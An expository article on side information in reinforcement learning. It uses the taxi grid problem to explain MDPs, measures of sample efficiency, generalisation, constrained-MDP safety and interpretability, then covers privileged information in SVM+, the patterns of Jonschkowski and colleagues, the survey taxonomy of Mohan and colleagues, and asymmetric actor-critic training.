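# Side information in reinforcement learning: how extra knowledge is used, and whether it improves efficiency, generalisation, interpretability and safety

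## Reinforcement learning and the four aims of extra information

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being told the right action. After each action, it receives a new situation and a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robot arms and the optimisation of chemical reactions. But learning this way takes a great many attempts, and performance often drops when a small detail of the environment changes. The people who build such systems usually know things about the task that the agent would otherwise have to discover. Side information is this kind of knowledge, which is useful for learning but absent from the formal problem the agent receives.

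In their survey *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023) name four aims that side information can serve: sample efficiency, generalisation, interpretability and safety. Whether it serves them depends on how one measures each, and most measures build on the mathematics of the basic reinforcement learning problem.

### How a reinforcement learner works

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, describes a small problem that is a useful example. A taxi drives on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, four of which are named Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. A passenger waits at one of the four and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger, or put the passenger down. Every action loses 1 point, a delivery earns 20, and an illegal attempt to pick up or put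 down the passenger scores −10. A move into a wall leaves the taxi where it was but still loses the point. The Gymnasium software library includes a version of the problem, the Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, with the same grid size and the same number of states and actions.

Formally, such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) with five parts, $\langle S, A, R, P, \rho \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states. In the taxi problem, a state combines the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (5, including "in the taxi") and the destination (4), giving 500 states. $A$ is the set of actions, of which the taxi has six. $R$ gives the reward for an action in a state, $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the taxi's earlier route makes no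 difference.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The total reward that a policy collects is its return. A trip of ten moves with one pick-up and one put-down takes twelve actions, so its return is 20 − 12 = 8. Where a task has no natural end this sum can grow without limit, and the usual remedy is to multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

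$$G(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$.

A small change in $\gamma$ can have a large effect. The same twelve-action trip is worth about 6.5 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but about −0.9 with $\gamma = 0.9$, because the 20 points at the end shrink to roughly 6 while the early penalties count almost in full.

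The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from that state onwards under policy $\pi$. The action-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. An agent that had the best possible action-values, $Q^*$, would only need to pick the largest one in each state. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms, estimates them in a table. For the taxi the table has 500 × 6 = 3,000 entries, and after each step the algorithm nudges one of them:

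$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the table starts at zero, with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting. The first time the taxi drops a passenger off correctly, the entry for that action becomes −1 + 20 = 19. The next time the taxi drives that passenger from an adjacent square into the destination square, the entry for that move becomes −1 + 19 = 18. The reward's effect spreads back from the goal one step per visit, so long tasks with rare rewards are slow to learn.

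When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table. Actor-critic methods train two components: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates value and is used to judge the actor's choices. After each step, training computes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, the change in estimated return once the reward and new state are known. If the critic's estimate is 10 for the old state and 12 for the new one, a move with a reward of -1 gives -1 + 12 - 10 = +1 (again without discounting), and the update makes that move more likely. Only the actor has to run after training.

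All this assumes that the agent sees the whole state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it receives an observation instead, and different states may produce the same observation. Suppose the taxi can see the passenger only when both are on the same square. The best move from the middle of the grid then depends on what the taxi has already observed. If it has visited Red and found no one, the passenger is at Green, Blue or Yellow with probability one third each. Such a distribution over possible states is called a belief. A good policy for a POMDP has to maintain a belief or do something equivalent, such as taking the whole history of observations and actions as input. This is harder to learn than a policy that uses only the current observation.

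### What a designer may know

The taxi agent receives only rewards and observations. Its designer may have a street map, and so know before the first trip which moves end at a wall. If the agent trains in a simulator, the designer's program also holds the passenger's true location at every moment, even when the taxi's sensors do not supply it. Some streets may be off limits, whatever the reward for using them. *Incorporating Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post on the survey by Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, adds how a city is divided into zones, where passengers gather and at what times of day demand is high. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by Diuk, Cohen and Littman, starts from knowledge that the world consists of objects that interact in regular ways.

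Symmetry is another candidate, but it also shows how such knowledge can mislead an agent. On an empty grid, the mirror image of a good route east is an equally good route west, so the agent could learn two routes from each trip. But Farama Foundation's map has three interior walls, each two squares long, and no reflection of the grid leaves their layout unchanged. An agent that assumed the map was symmetrical would sometimes drive into a wall, lose a point and stay where it was.

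### Sample efficiency

In everyday use, a method is more sample-efficient than another if it earns more reward after the same number of steps. The theoretical literature has a sharper notion, due to Sham Kakade's work of 2003. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) states it as the number of time steps $t$ on which

$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \epsilon$$

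where $\mathcal{A}_t$ is whatever the algorithm is doing at time $t$, $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the analyst picks. The count is of steps on which the agent's policy is more than $\epsilon$ worse than optimal from where it stands. An algorithm earns the label PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the count stays below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The definition is still in service: *EUBRL* (2025) uses it to analyse a new exploration method.

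*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) distinguishes Kakade's definition of "sample complexity" from a second one, the number of episodes an algorithm needs before it stops and returns a good enough policy. Kakade's measure counts every bad stretch of driving but does not require the agent to announce when it has finished learning. The second measure counts every episode, good or bad, and suits a simulator in which crashes do no harm.

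Both are worst-case notions. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that a bound must hold for any MDP of the given size, from any starting state. Side information can help by narrowing the set of possible MDPs. An agent with a street map, for example, faces only those 500-state problems that fit the map. Proofs of lower bounds also suggest that side information can help. They typically build a family of MDPs that are nearly identical but have different best policies, so an agent needs long experience to tell them apart. A hint that distinguishes these MDPs removes the difficulty on which the proof depends.

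Side information can slow learning, as Dietterich's own experiment shows, although Mohan and colleagues write as though it routinely reduces sample complexity. Dietterich gave the learner a hierarchy of subtasks: get the passenger, deliver the passenger, and navigate to a named square as part of both. He tested it on a harder, "fickle" version of the taxi problem, in which each move went astray with probability 0.2 and the passenger changed destination with probability 0.3 soon after pick-up. With the hierarchy alone, the learner started better than plain Q-learning but took longer to converge, probably because the hierarchy needs more table entries (14,000 for the basic taxi problem, against 3,000 for the flat table). The hierarchy sped up convergence only when Dietterich also specified what each subtask could ignore, such as the destination while the taxi is on its way to the passenger,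 which cut the 14,000 entries to 632. The learner then reached the best policy that the hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, while plain Q-learning needed roughly twice as many to reach the same level.

That level was below the true optimum, however. Plain Q-learning eventually reached the optimum, while the hierarchical policy was slow to react when the passenger changed destination. Dietterich closed the gap by letting the agent gradually stop using the hierarchy to choose actions. The results are averages over 100 training runs, with settings tuned separately for each method. They show that which method counts as more efficient depends heavily on the level of performance chosen as the target.

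### Generalisation and transfer

An agent can master one grid and fail on the next. To study this, researchers work with a family of MDPs in which a context, such as the layout of the walls, determines which member the agent faces. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap as average return on the training contexts minus average return on the test contexts:

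$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = G(\pi, \mathcal{M}_{\text{train}}) - G(\pi, \mathcal{M}_{\text{test}})$$

Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, illustrates the usual procedure. The agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test levels. Transfer applies the same idea to a pair of problems. Mohan and colleagues measure the transfer of a policy $\pi$ from $\mathcal{M}_i$, where it trained, to $\mathcal{M}_j$ by $G(\pi, \mathcal{M}_i) - G(\pi, \mathcal{M}_j)$, either zero-shot or after a few updates on $\mathcal{M}_j$.

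A policy can have a small generalisation gap because it performs badly on both training and test problems. For example, a taxi that averages 8 points on its training maps and 5 on new ones has a gap of 3, while one that drives at random and scores equally badly on both has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues make this point and add that the gap also misleads when the test problems are easier than the training problems. They recommend return on the test problems as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement when predictable behaviour matters more than a high average. This advice matters for side information because restricting the policy can narrow the gap merely by lowering the training score.

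The same survey contains what may be the best general argument for side information. The definition of a family of MDPs does not require its members to have anything in common. It is easy to construct families in which experience with some members is useless for the others, and no algorithm can generalise in such a family without knowledge of the new cases. Generalisation therefore depends on some assumption about what stays the same, whether or not the designer states it.

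### Safety

The simplest way to keep the taxi out of a forbidden street is a penalty in the reward. It is also unreliable. If the penalty is 3 points and the street saves five moves, the return-maximising policy takes the street and comes out 2 points ahead. The standard formal treatment therefore keeps two accounts. In the words of *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the reward "measures task performance" and a separate cost "measures safety". The agent's problem is then to maximise expected return subject to a limit $b$ on expected cost:

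$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le b$$

This is a constrained MDP. Papers abbreviate it to CMDP, which the generalisation literature also uses for contextual MDPs. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general version of the constrained MDP, with several costs and a limit for each.

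The limit applies to average cost, so a policy can comply and still commit violations. Suppose each entry into the forbidden street costs 1, $b$ is 0.1 and costs are not discounted. A taxi that enters once in every ten trips complies, and so does one that stays out for 99 trips and enters ten times on the hundredth. Since costs cannot be negative, a limit of zero amounts to a prohibition, but any higher limit allows some violations. Discounting loosens the limit further because later violations count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 200 steps into the episode counts for only 0.13 of a violation at the start. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many benchmark tasks state the limit as a plain sum over the episode even though the theory uses discounted costs, so a reported cost means little unless the reader knows whether it is discounted.

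The formula also doesn't cover what happens while the agent is still learning. An agent whose final policy satisfies the limit may have broken it thousands of times during training, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on a road. Mohan and colleagues therefore treat safe exploration as a separate goal, though they concede that it may reduce sample efficiency or generalisation. Limits can also apply to whole trajectories or, more strictly, to single states and actions. A shield enforces the stricter kind by blocking an unsafe action before the agent can take it.

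### Interpretability

There is no formula for interpretability. The usual starting point is Lipton (2016), *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which complained that the word had "no formal technical meaning" and split one of its senses, transparency, into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it converges. Mohan and colleagues adopt this list for reinforcement learning and call the last property simply "transparency". Lipton, however, wrote mainly about supervised learning and set reinforcement learning aside.

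The taxi's table shows that a model can have some of these properties without fully having the others. Each of its 3,000 entries has a plain meaning, such as the expected return from driving north from a given square with the passenger at Red and bound for Green. Q-learning is proven to converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A person can reproduce any single decision by comparing six numbers, but nobody can hold all 3,000 in mind and say what the taxi will do in general. Lipton noted this ambiguity and suggested that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of a model and one for the work of a single prediction. He also denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

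Interpretability is hard to measure, first because what counts as "reasonable" depends on who is doing the calculating. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no set protocol for measuring simulatability or decomposability. Its own survey scored simulatability by the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas an earlier study had measured how far people's estimates fell from a model's actual output. A decade after Lipton, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts models by his three properties. Mohan and colleagues decline to offer a metric because any score would be partly subjective and might change with the environment. They ask instead whether the separate parts of an agent are simulatable, or make its choice of actions easier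 to follow. Interpretability scores from different experiments can therefore seldom be compared, unlike two returns on the same taxi grid.

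## What counts as side information

The idea of side information came to reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a program learns a function from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Ordinary training data are pairs, such as an image $x$ and its label $y$. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, started from the observation that human teachers give students more than right answers. They also explain, comment and compare. Vapnik and Vashist proposed to give a learning program something similar, and named the approach learning using privileged information. (Vapnik had earlier called the information "hidden".)

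Each training example becomes a triplet $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is the privileged information, but the program must learn a function of $x$ alone. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) give the example of predicting before an operation how the patient will be three weeks afterwards. The records of past patients also show which complications arose in surgery and how symptoms developed in the first two weeks. These details are not yet available for a patient awaiting surgery. In their second example, a pathologist's report accompanies each biopsy image during training, and the trained program must classify new images without a report.

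### How privileged information can speed up learning

Vapnik and Vashist worked with support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible on either side. In real data the classes often overlap, so no boundary classifies every example correctly. The method then assigns each training example a slack, which measures how far the example falls short of the margin on its correct side. If there are $\ell$ examples and the boundary has $N$ parameters, the method must estimate $N + \ell$ numbers from only $\ell$ observations.

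This seems to require many more training examples. If a perfect boundary exists, learning theory bounds the error on new examples by a term that shrinks as $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of training examples. Without one, the term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Reducing the term to about 0.003 takes some 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that the slacks account for the difference. In support, they cite a theorem from the 2009 paper, which shows that if a teacher could tell the program the correct slack of every training example, the faster rate would return even for overlapping classes.

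No real teacher knows the slacks. The algorithm SVM+ therefore estimates them as a function of the privileged information, on the idea that a pathologist's report may indicate which images are hard to classify. It learns two functions together, a decision function $f$ of $x$ and a correcting function $f^*$ of $x^*$, and only $f$ is needed after training. With probability $1 - \eta$, and up to logarithmic factors,

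$$P(\text{error}) \le P\big(f^*(x^*) \ge 0\big) + O^*\!\left(\frac{h + h^* - \ln \eta}{\ell}\right)$$

where $h$ and $h^*$ measure the richness of the two sets of functions from which the program chooses. The last term shrinks at the fast rate. The first term is the probability that the correcting function calls for a correction, and it approaches its own best value at a speed that depends on the privileged information. In standard cases that speed is the slow $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ again. So the theorem implies a gain only if the teacher has chosen the information well. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, likewise attach conditions to the faster rate, and *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) describes the 2009 improvement as holding when the class of privileged information is low-dimensional.

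Early experiments had similarly uneven results. Vapnik's *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher* reports 77 tasks of telling protein families apart by their amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' 3D structures as privileged information. SVM+ cut the error rate at least fivefold in 9 tasks and did not improve it in 11. For one pair of families, the error fell from 43.3% to 6.7%. For another, it stayed at 36.2%, although an SVM with access to the 3D structures made no errors. Information that is enough to determine the answer may therefore be of no use to a program that won't have it later.

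Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, points out that the solutions open to SVM+ include those of the ordinary SVM, so in principle the algorithm can reject unhelpful privileged information if its settings are right. But it has four settings to tune instead of two. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, proved that an SVM with a suitable weight on each training example can always reproduce an SVM+ solution, but SVM+ cannot always reproduce the solution of a weighted SVM. On this account, the pathologist's report only determines how much each image counts in SVM+. Another way to use such a report is distillation, which trains a teacher model first and then a student that learns from it. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) contrasts this sequence with the joint training of SVM+.

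### Data from neither the input nor the output

Jonschkowski, Höfer and Brock (2015) broadened the idea in *Patterns for Learning with Side Information*. They define side information as data that come from neither the input space nor the output space of the target function but carry useful information about it. The program uses these data in training but not for prediction. Jonschkowski and colleagues regard "privileged information" as another name for the same thing. They showed that several established, independently developed methods fit this description.

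Their introductory example is a function with three known values: 3 gives 14, 5 gives 30 and 2 gives 9. Infinitely many functions fit. One is $x^2 + 5$, which gives 21 for an input of 4. Another is $x^2 + 5 + (x-2)(x-3)(x-5)$, which gives 19. Now suppose the program also receives the numbers 9, 25 and 4, with the assumption that they are intermediate results:

$$3 \mapsto 9 \mapsto 14, \qquad 5 \mapsto 25 \mapsto 30, \qquad 2 \mapsto 4 \mapsto 9$$

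The first step looks like squaring and the second like adding 5. The assumption matters as much as the numbers, because without it we wouldn't know how 9, 25 and 4 relate to the function. Jonschkowski and colleagues call such an assumption a prior. They say that the side information and the prior together "reveal" the function, which is slightly too strong, since a more complicated first step could pass through the same points. But the problem is now split into two easier ones, and the second step has three points on a straight line, when two would be enough to determine the line.

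In general the program minimises two quantities:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathcal{L}_f\big(f \mid \{x_i, y_i\}\big) \qquad\qquad \min_{f,\,\beta}\; \mathcal{L}_z\big(f, \beta \mid \{x_i, y_i\}, \{z_j\}\big)$$

The main objective $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the ordinary prediction error. The side objective $\mathcal{L}_z$ measures how far the function departs from the prior about the side information $z$, and may involve an auxiliary function $\beta$ used only during training. Most of the methods split $f$ into two parts, $f(x) = \psi(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ turns the input into an intermediate representation $s$ and $\psi$ predicts the output from $s$. In the example, $\phi$ squares the input and $\psi$ adds 5. The side objective shapes $\phi$ in one of four main ways.

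| Pattern | What $z$ is | Aim of the side objective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | An intermediate result | $\phi(x)$ close to $z$ | Local 3D structure of a protein, for predicting which of its parts touch |
| Multi-task | The output of a related function of $x$ | $\beta(\phi(x))$ close to $z$ | An object's pose, for recognising the object |
| Multi-view | The input of a related function with output $y$ | $\beta(z)$ close to $\phi(x)$ | Depth images, for recognising objects in colour images |
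| Pairwise | A relation between two examples | $\phi(x_i)$ and $\phi(x_j)$ related as $z_{ij}$ indicates | Closeness in time, as a sign that two images show similar things |

SVM+ fits the pairwise pattern, since examples with similar privileged information should get similar slacks. Another pairwise prior is that the same action should change the representation in the same way wherever it occurs, which Jonschkowski and Brock also applied to robot navigation. Some of these objectives can be satisfied perfectly if $\phi$ maps every input to the same value, because similar examples then have identical representations, but the program has learned nothing. To avoid this, one can add a constraint, such as requiring the representation to vary, or train on the main objective at the same time.

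### Two experiments on matching the prior to the information

Jonschkowski and colleagues tested the patterns on an artificial task and on handwriting. In the artificial task, an agent moves at random along a line, and the program must determine which side of zero the agent is on. The program receives 50 numbers, a random mixture of the agent's position and 49 distractors. The distractors move in the same random way as the agent, so they can't be identified by their size or speed. Logistic regression and two methods that also use unlabelled observations, tested for comparison, all failed to solve the task with the data available, even though the regression used the settings that scored best on the test data.

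Three kinds of side information helped, each with different patterns. When the program received a slightly noisy version of the true position, every applicable pattern worked except one variant of multi-view learning. When it received a second set of 25 numbers that mixed the position with new distractors, another variant of multi-view learning was clearly best, provided the program trained on both objectives at once. The multi-task pattern did worse than plain logistic regression, plausibly because it required the program to predict 25 numbers that consisted mostly of distractors. When the side information was the agent's latest movement, the pairwise pattern did as well as the methods given the true position.

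The handwriting task was to recognise 20 characters in small images with stray lines drawn across them. The side information was the path of the pen, recorded as 32 points. The training set had 100 images per character, each with its pen path, but the number of labelled images varied. With 5 labelled images per character, the best method did as well as the comparison methods did with 100.

Only the multi-task pattern produced that result, and only after a clustering algorithm had sorted the pen paths into 32 categories. With the raw coordinates, multi-task learning did not improve performance much, and the direct pattern brought only some improvement. An image does not show where the pen started, so a program cannot recover the exact path from it. Jonschkowski and colleagues therefore sorted the paths so that the program had to predict only a rough category, which is a more reasonable task.

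The program needed fewer labels, but it still needed a pen path for each of its 2,000 images. The categories may also have been close to labels already, since 32 clusters of pen paths for 20 characters, each written in one stroke, probably correspond fairly well to the characters. That would make the result less surprising, though no less useful to someone who has recorded pen paths but no labels.

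Jonschkowski and colleagues conclude that side information improves generalisation when it matches the prior that the pattern imposes. The artificial task supports this well, because they built the 25-number data to fit the multi-view prior and the multi-view pattern performed best. In the handwriting task, the match is harder to judge beforehand. The same pen paths helped greatly or hardly at all, depending on how the experimenters encoded them, and they give no measure of fit that would have predicted which. A designer with a new problem may therefore have to try several patterns, and that effort offsets some of what the side information saves.

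### From a function to a whole learner

A reinforcement learner has no correct outputs to copy, but it has more places where knowledge can enter. Jonschkowski and colleagues considered the extension straightforward. Mohan and colleagues carried it out, and define side information for reinforcement learning as "additional information not provided in the original MDP definition". They describe a learner together with its problem as a pipeline of nine components:

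$$\Omega = \langle S, A, R, P, Q, \pi, \hat{\mathcal{M}}, J, \mathcal{E} \rangle$$

The first four come from the MDP, and $Q$ and $\pi$ are the action-values and the policy. The other three are a learned model of the environment $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$, the training objective $J$ and the environment $\mathcal{E}$ itself. Side information enters through a map

$$\beta : \Omega \to \Omega \times \mathcal{Z}$$

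which adds to the pipeline a function $Z$ that operates on one or more of its components. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the auxiliary function of 2015.) For instance, $Z$ may be an encoder that compresses each state into a shorter code, which the policy then uses in place of the state.

This definition is mathematically weak because it places no condition on $Z$. An encoder that scrambles the states satisfies it as well as one that groups them sensibly. It also doesn't capture the match between information and prior on which the 2015 results depended. It is more useful as a checklist, because a designer can go through the nine components and ask what knowledge is available about each.

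Most of the survey concerns one kind of side information, knowledge of how a problem breaks into parts, which Mohan and colleagues call structure. They distinguish four degrees. A latent representation compresses the whole problem into one code. A factored one keeps separate variables, such as the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination. A relational one adds how the parts relate to each other, for example that the passenger is in the taxi. A modular one divides the task into pieces, such as fetching and delivering, each with its own policy or value function.

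### Seven ways to build knowledge into a taxi agent

The survey then sorts methods by how they use this knowledge, and illustrates each of its seven patterns with a taxi service. The abstraction pattern replaces a component with a simpler one. Mohan and colleagues suggest reducing the state to the taxi's square, the current passenger's destination and whether the passenger is on board. In the 500-state taxi problem, this would leave 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states, but the agent could not distinguish a passenger waiting at Red from one waiting at Blue, so it could not choose which way to drive. An alternative is to keep the passenger's location while the passenger is waiting, and the destination once the passenger is on board. This also leaves 200 states, but it merges only states that share the same best move. Mohan and colleagues warn that too much abstraction loses critical information. Since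 both versions remove the same number of states, that number is a poor guide to whether an abstraction goes too far.

Augmentation adds something to a component without changing the original. For example, the taxi's policy might receive the hour of the day as an extra input, because traffic and demand vary with it. For an agent that stores what it learns about each state in a table, 24 possible hours would turn 500 states into 12,000, so the hour has to improve decisions enough to justify the extra learning. A neural network can apply what it learns about one hour to others, but it may also overfit to coincidences in the training data.

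Auxiliary optimisation changes what training optimises. For example, an empty taxi could earn a small bonus for staying near places where passengers often appear. The bonus must not undermine the original task. If it were 2 points per step, against the usual loss of 1, a taxi could gain a point per step by waiting there for ever without carrying anyone. This pattern also includes constraints on the policy.

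In the auxiliary model pattern, the knowledge goes into a model of the environment, which generates some or all of the agent's training experience. The taxi might learn a model of city traffic and use it to plan routes around congestion, or it could train in a rough simulator of the city. The environment generation pattern uses the knowledge to shape the tasks the agent trains on. The taxi could start on an empty grid, with traffic and varied destinations added later. The sequence of tasks needs to cover the range of cases the agent will face, or the agent will overfit to the cases it saw in training.

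The explicitly designed pattern, as Mohan and colleagues call it, builds the knowledge into the learner's architecture. A neural network could process the city grid as an image with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position. Separate parts of the network could locate passengers and plan routes. This design takes a lot of manual work, but a person can then examine each part separately.

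The remaining pattern is the portfolio, also called "warehouse" in the survey. The agent stores what it has already learned, usually policies or value functions and sometimes models, and combines them to solve new tasks. The taxi might store a policy for each district or time of day. In the small grid, it could store four policies, which lead from any square to Red, Green, Blue or Yellow respectively. If the task changes so that two passengers wait at once, the agent has to learn only the order in which to use these policies.

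Much of this work predates deep learning. Sutton and colleagues (1999) define an option as a policy together with a rule for when it ends. A higher-level policy can choose an option as though it were a single action. Later methods often call the stored policies skills. Devin and colleagues (2017) instead store modules, some specific to a robot and others specific to a task. Gaya and colleagues (2022) store policies that share parameters and form new policies as weighted combinations of the old ones. Other methods store models. For example, Lee and Chung (2021) combine several models of an environment's dynamics so that an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar environment after a little experience.

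Mohan and colleagues identify two practical problems with portfolios: deciding how large and varied the store should be, and keeping it from making the agent rely too heavily on what it learned before. If a new wall blocks the stored route to Red, a taxi that follows the route without further learning will keep driving into it. The survey found portfolios mostly in work on sample efficiency and generalisation, and its table of them has no entry under safety. Portfolios are also an unusual kind of side information because the agent produces them itself. A policy learned on the first task becomes side information only when a second task begins.

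The seven categories overlap. An extra training objective is often used to learn an abstraction, which puts the method in two categories. The work of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021) on abstract automata falls into three: abstraction, auxiliary model and portfolio.

### Problems with the new definition

Mohan and colleagues present their definition as a translation of the one from 2015, but it changes the meaning in at least two respects. First, it no longer requires that the information be absent after training. For Vapnik and Izmailov, the "crucial point" was that the student has to work without the privileged information, and the 2015 definition kept that condition. A critic that sees the simulator's full state and is used only in training would meet it. The hour of the day would not if the policy takes it as an input, because the policy then needs a clock for as long as it runs. Mohan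 and colleagues nonetheless give "privileged information" as a synonym. In practice, an agent that relies on a clock fails if the clock fails, whereas an agent whose teacher saw hidden variables has to make up for not seeing them itself.

The second change is that side information can be knowledge rather than data. In 2015 it was a set of samples $z_j$, and the prior was a separate assumption about how those samples related to the function. The symmetry of a grid is an assumption with no samples, so the question is whether the grid is symmetric, not whether the data match the prior.

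The phrase "not provided in the original MDP definition" is a bigger problem because, taken literally, it excludes a street map. The map shows where the walls are, which is a fact about $P$, and $P$ is part of the MDP. Symmetries are excluded for the same reason, since they are properties of $P$ and $R$. The five parts of an MDP together determine its best policy, so someone who knew them all and had unlimited time to calculate could find that policy without any experience.

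In a partially observable task, a taxi may be unable to sense its passenger's location. That location is still part of the state, and so part of the formal problem. It is also a clear case of privileged information, because only the simulator can supply it. A definition of side information that excludes everything in the formal problem would therefore leave out the case for which Vapnik and Vashist introduced the term "privileged information".

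The learner lacks both the map and the passenger's location, so it makes better sense to define side information by what the learner receives than by what the mathematical definition of the problem includes. A map helps an algorithm that has to discover $P$ by trial and error, but not a planning program that starts with $P$. Mohan and colleagues seem to intend this definition, since their auxiliary model pattern is largely about knowledge of $P$. The drawback is that the same fact may be side information in one experiment and part of the problem in another. A report that some piece of knowledge halved the training time therefore means little unless readers know what the comparison agent already had.

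A safety rule can also be either side information or part of the problem, depending on how the task is defined. Suppose a street is off limits and the taxi's MDP has no term for this. The rule is then side information, and a designer can use it to restrict the agent's actions. Once the designer restates the task as a constrained MDP, the rule is part of the problem, and an agent that ignores it is solving a different problem. The constrained task can still have side information. For example, the agent may be given the cost limit but not told which streets incur a cost, and a list of forbidden streets would let it avoid them without having to drive down them first.

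If an agent with the rule earns less reward than one without it, the difference may be a necessary result of obeying the rule, and it doesn't show how quickly either agent learns. A fair test of whether knowing the rule helps learning compares agents that must all avoid the forbidden street, when only one of them knows from the start which street it is.

### What a count of publications can show

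Mohan and colleagues also counted the papers that use each pattern, which they call a meta-analysis. In medicine, that term usually means pooling the measured effects from many trials. For each of the four aims, a chart shows the share of publications that use each pattern. Abstraction appears most often in work on generalisation, auxiliary optimisation in work on safety, where constraints are common, and explicitly designed architectures in work on interpretability. Auxiliary models tend to appear in work on sample efficiency.

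These are facts about what researchers have tried. The survey does not record how much each method improved on its comparison, how many runs supported the result, or how often the same idea failed and went unpublished. The patterns also can't be compared on equal terms, since a paper can appear under several of them. Where a table has a gap, Mohan and colleagues say only that they found no literature, and they present the gap as an opening for research.

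However, some of their advice is stronger than a count can justify. They call relational abstractions "an excellent choice for interpretability" and cite two methods in support, but they don't compare how well people understood the resulting agents. They also leave out theory. This is a reasonable way to limit a long survey, but it excludes the proofs that bound Kakade's count of poor decisions, which they use to define sample efficiency.

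The chart also doesn't show when side information makes results worse. In the 2015 experiment on an artificial task, one pattern for using side information came close to the best possible result, while another, given the same information, did worse than a program with none. A count of publications would record that experiment only as one paper on generalisation.

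## Critics and teachers that see more than the agent

A simulator holds information that the agent's sensors don't provide, and reinforcement learning has two main ways to use it in training. The critic can take it as input when evaluating the actor's choices, or a teacher policy can learn with it and a student can then copy the teacher. Either way, the trained agent acts without the information, the same condition that Vapnik and Vashist set for using extra information in supervised learning.

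A small problem shows where each method can go wrong. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, and a prize is equally likely to be behind either. Opening either door ends the attempt, and the agent gains 1 point if the prize is there or loses 1 point if it isn't. The agent can first look through a window to see where the prize is, but loses 0.1 points for looking. An agent that guesses scores 0 on average, while one that looks and then opens the correct door scores 0.9.

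### A critic that reads the simulator's state

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images. For each simulated attempt, the program picks a starting state and a goal. At every step, it renders an image $o$ of the current state $s$, and the actor uses the image to choose an action $a$. The program adds random noise to the action so that the arm also tries alternatives. The simulator then computes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the program stores the step in memory as both states and images.

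After each attempt, the program draws batches of stored steps. It trains the critic on the states and the actor on the images:

$$\min_Q \Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(o'))\big]\Big)^2 \qquad\qquad \max_\pi\; Q(s, \pi(o))$$

The critic learns to predict the return from the true positions of the arm and the block. The actor learns to choose, from the image alone, the action that the critic rates highest in the corresponding state. Both also receive the goal, the critic as a state and the actor as an image. The critic's task is much easier than it would be with images, because a state is a short list of numbers, while each image of the block task contains 40,000 numbers. Its estimates therefore become useful to the actor sooner. The designer can discard the critic after training, as *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019)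 notes.

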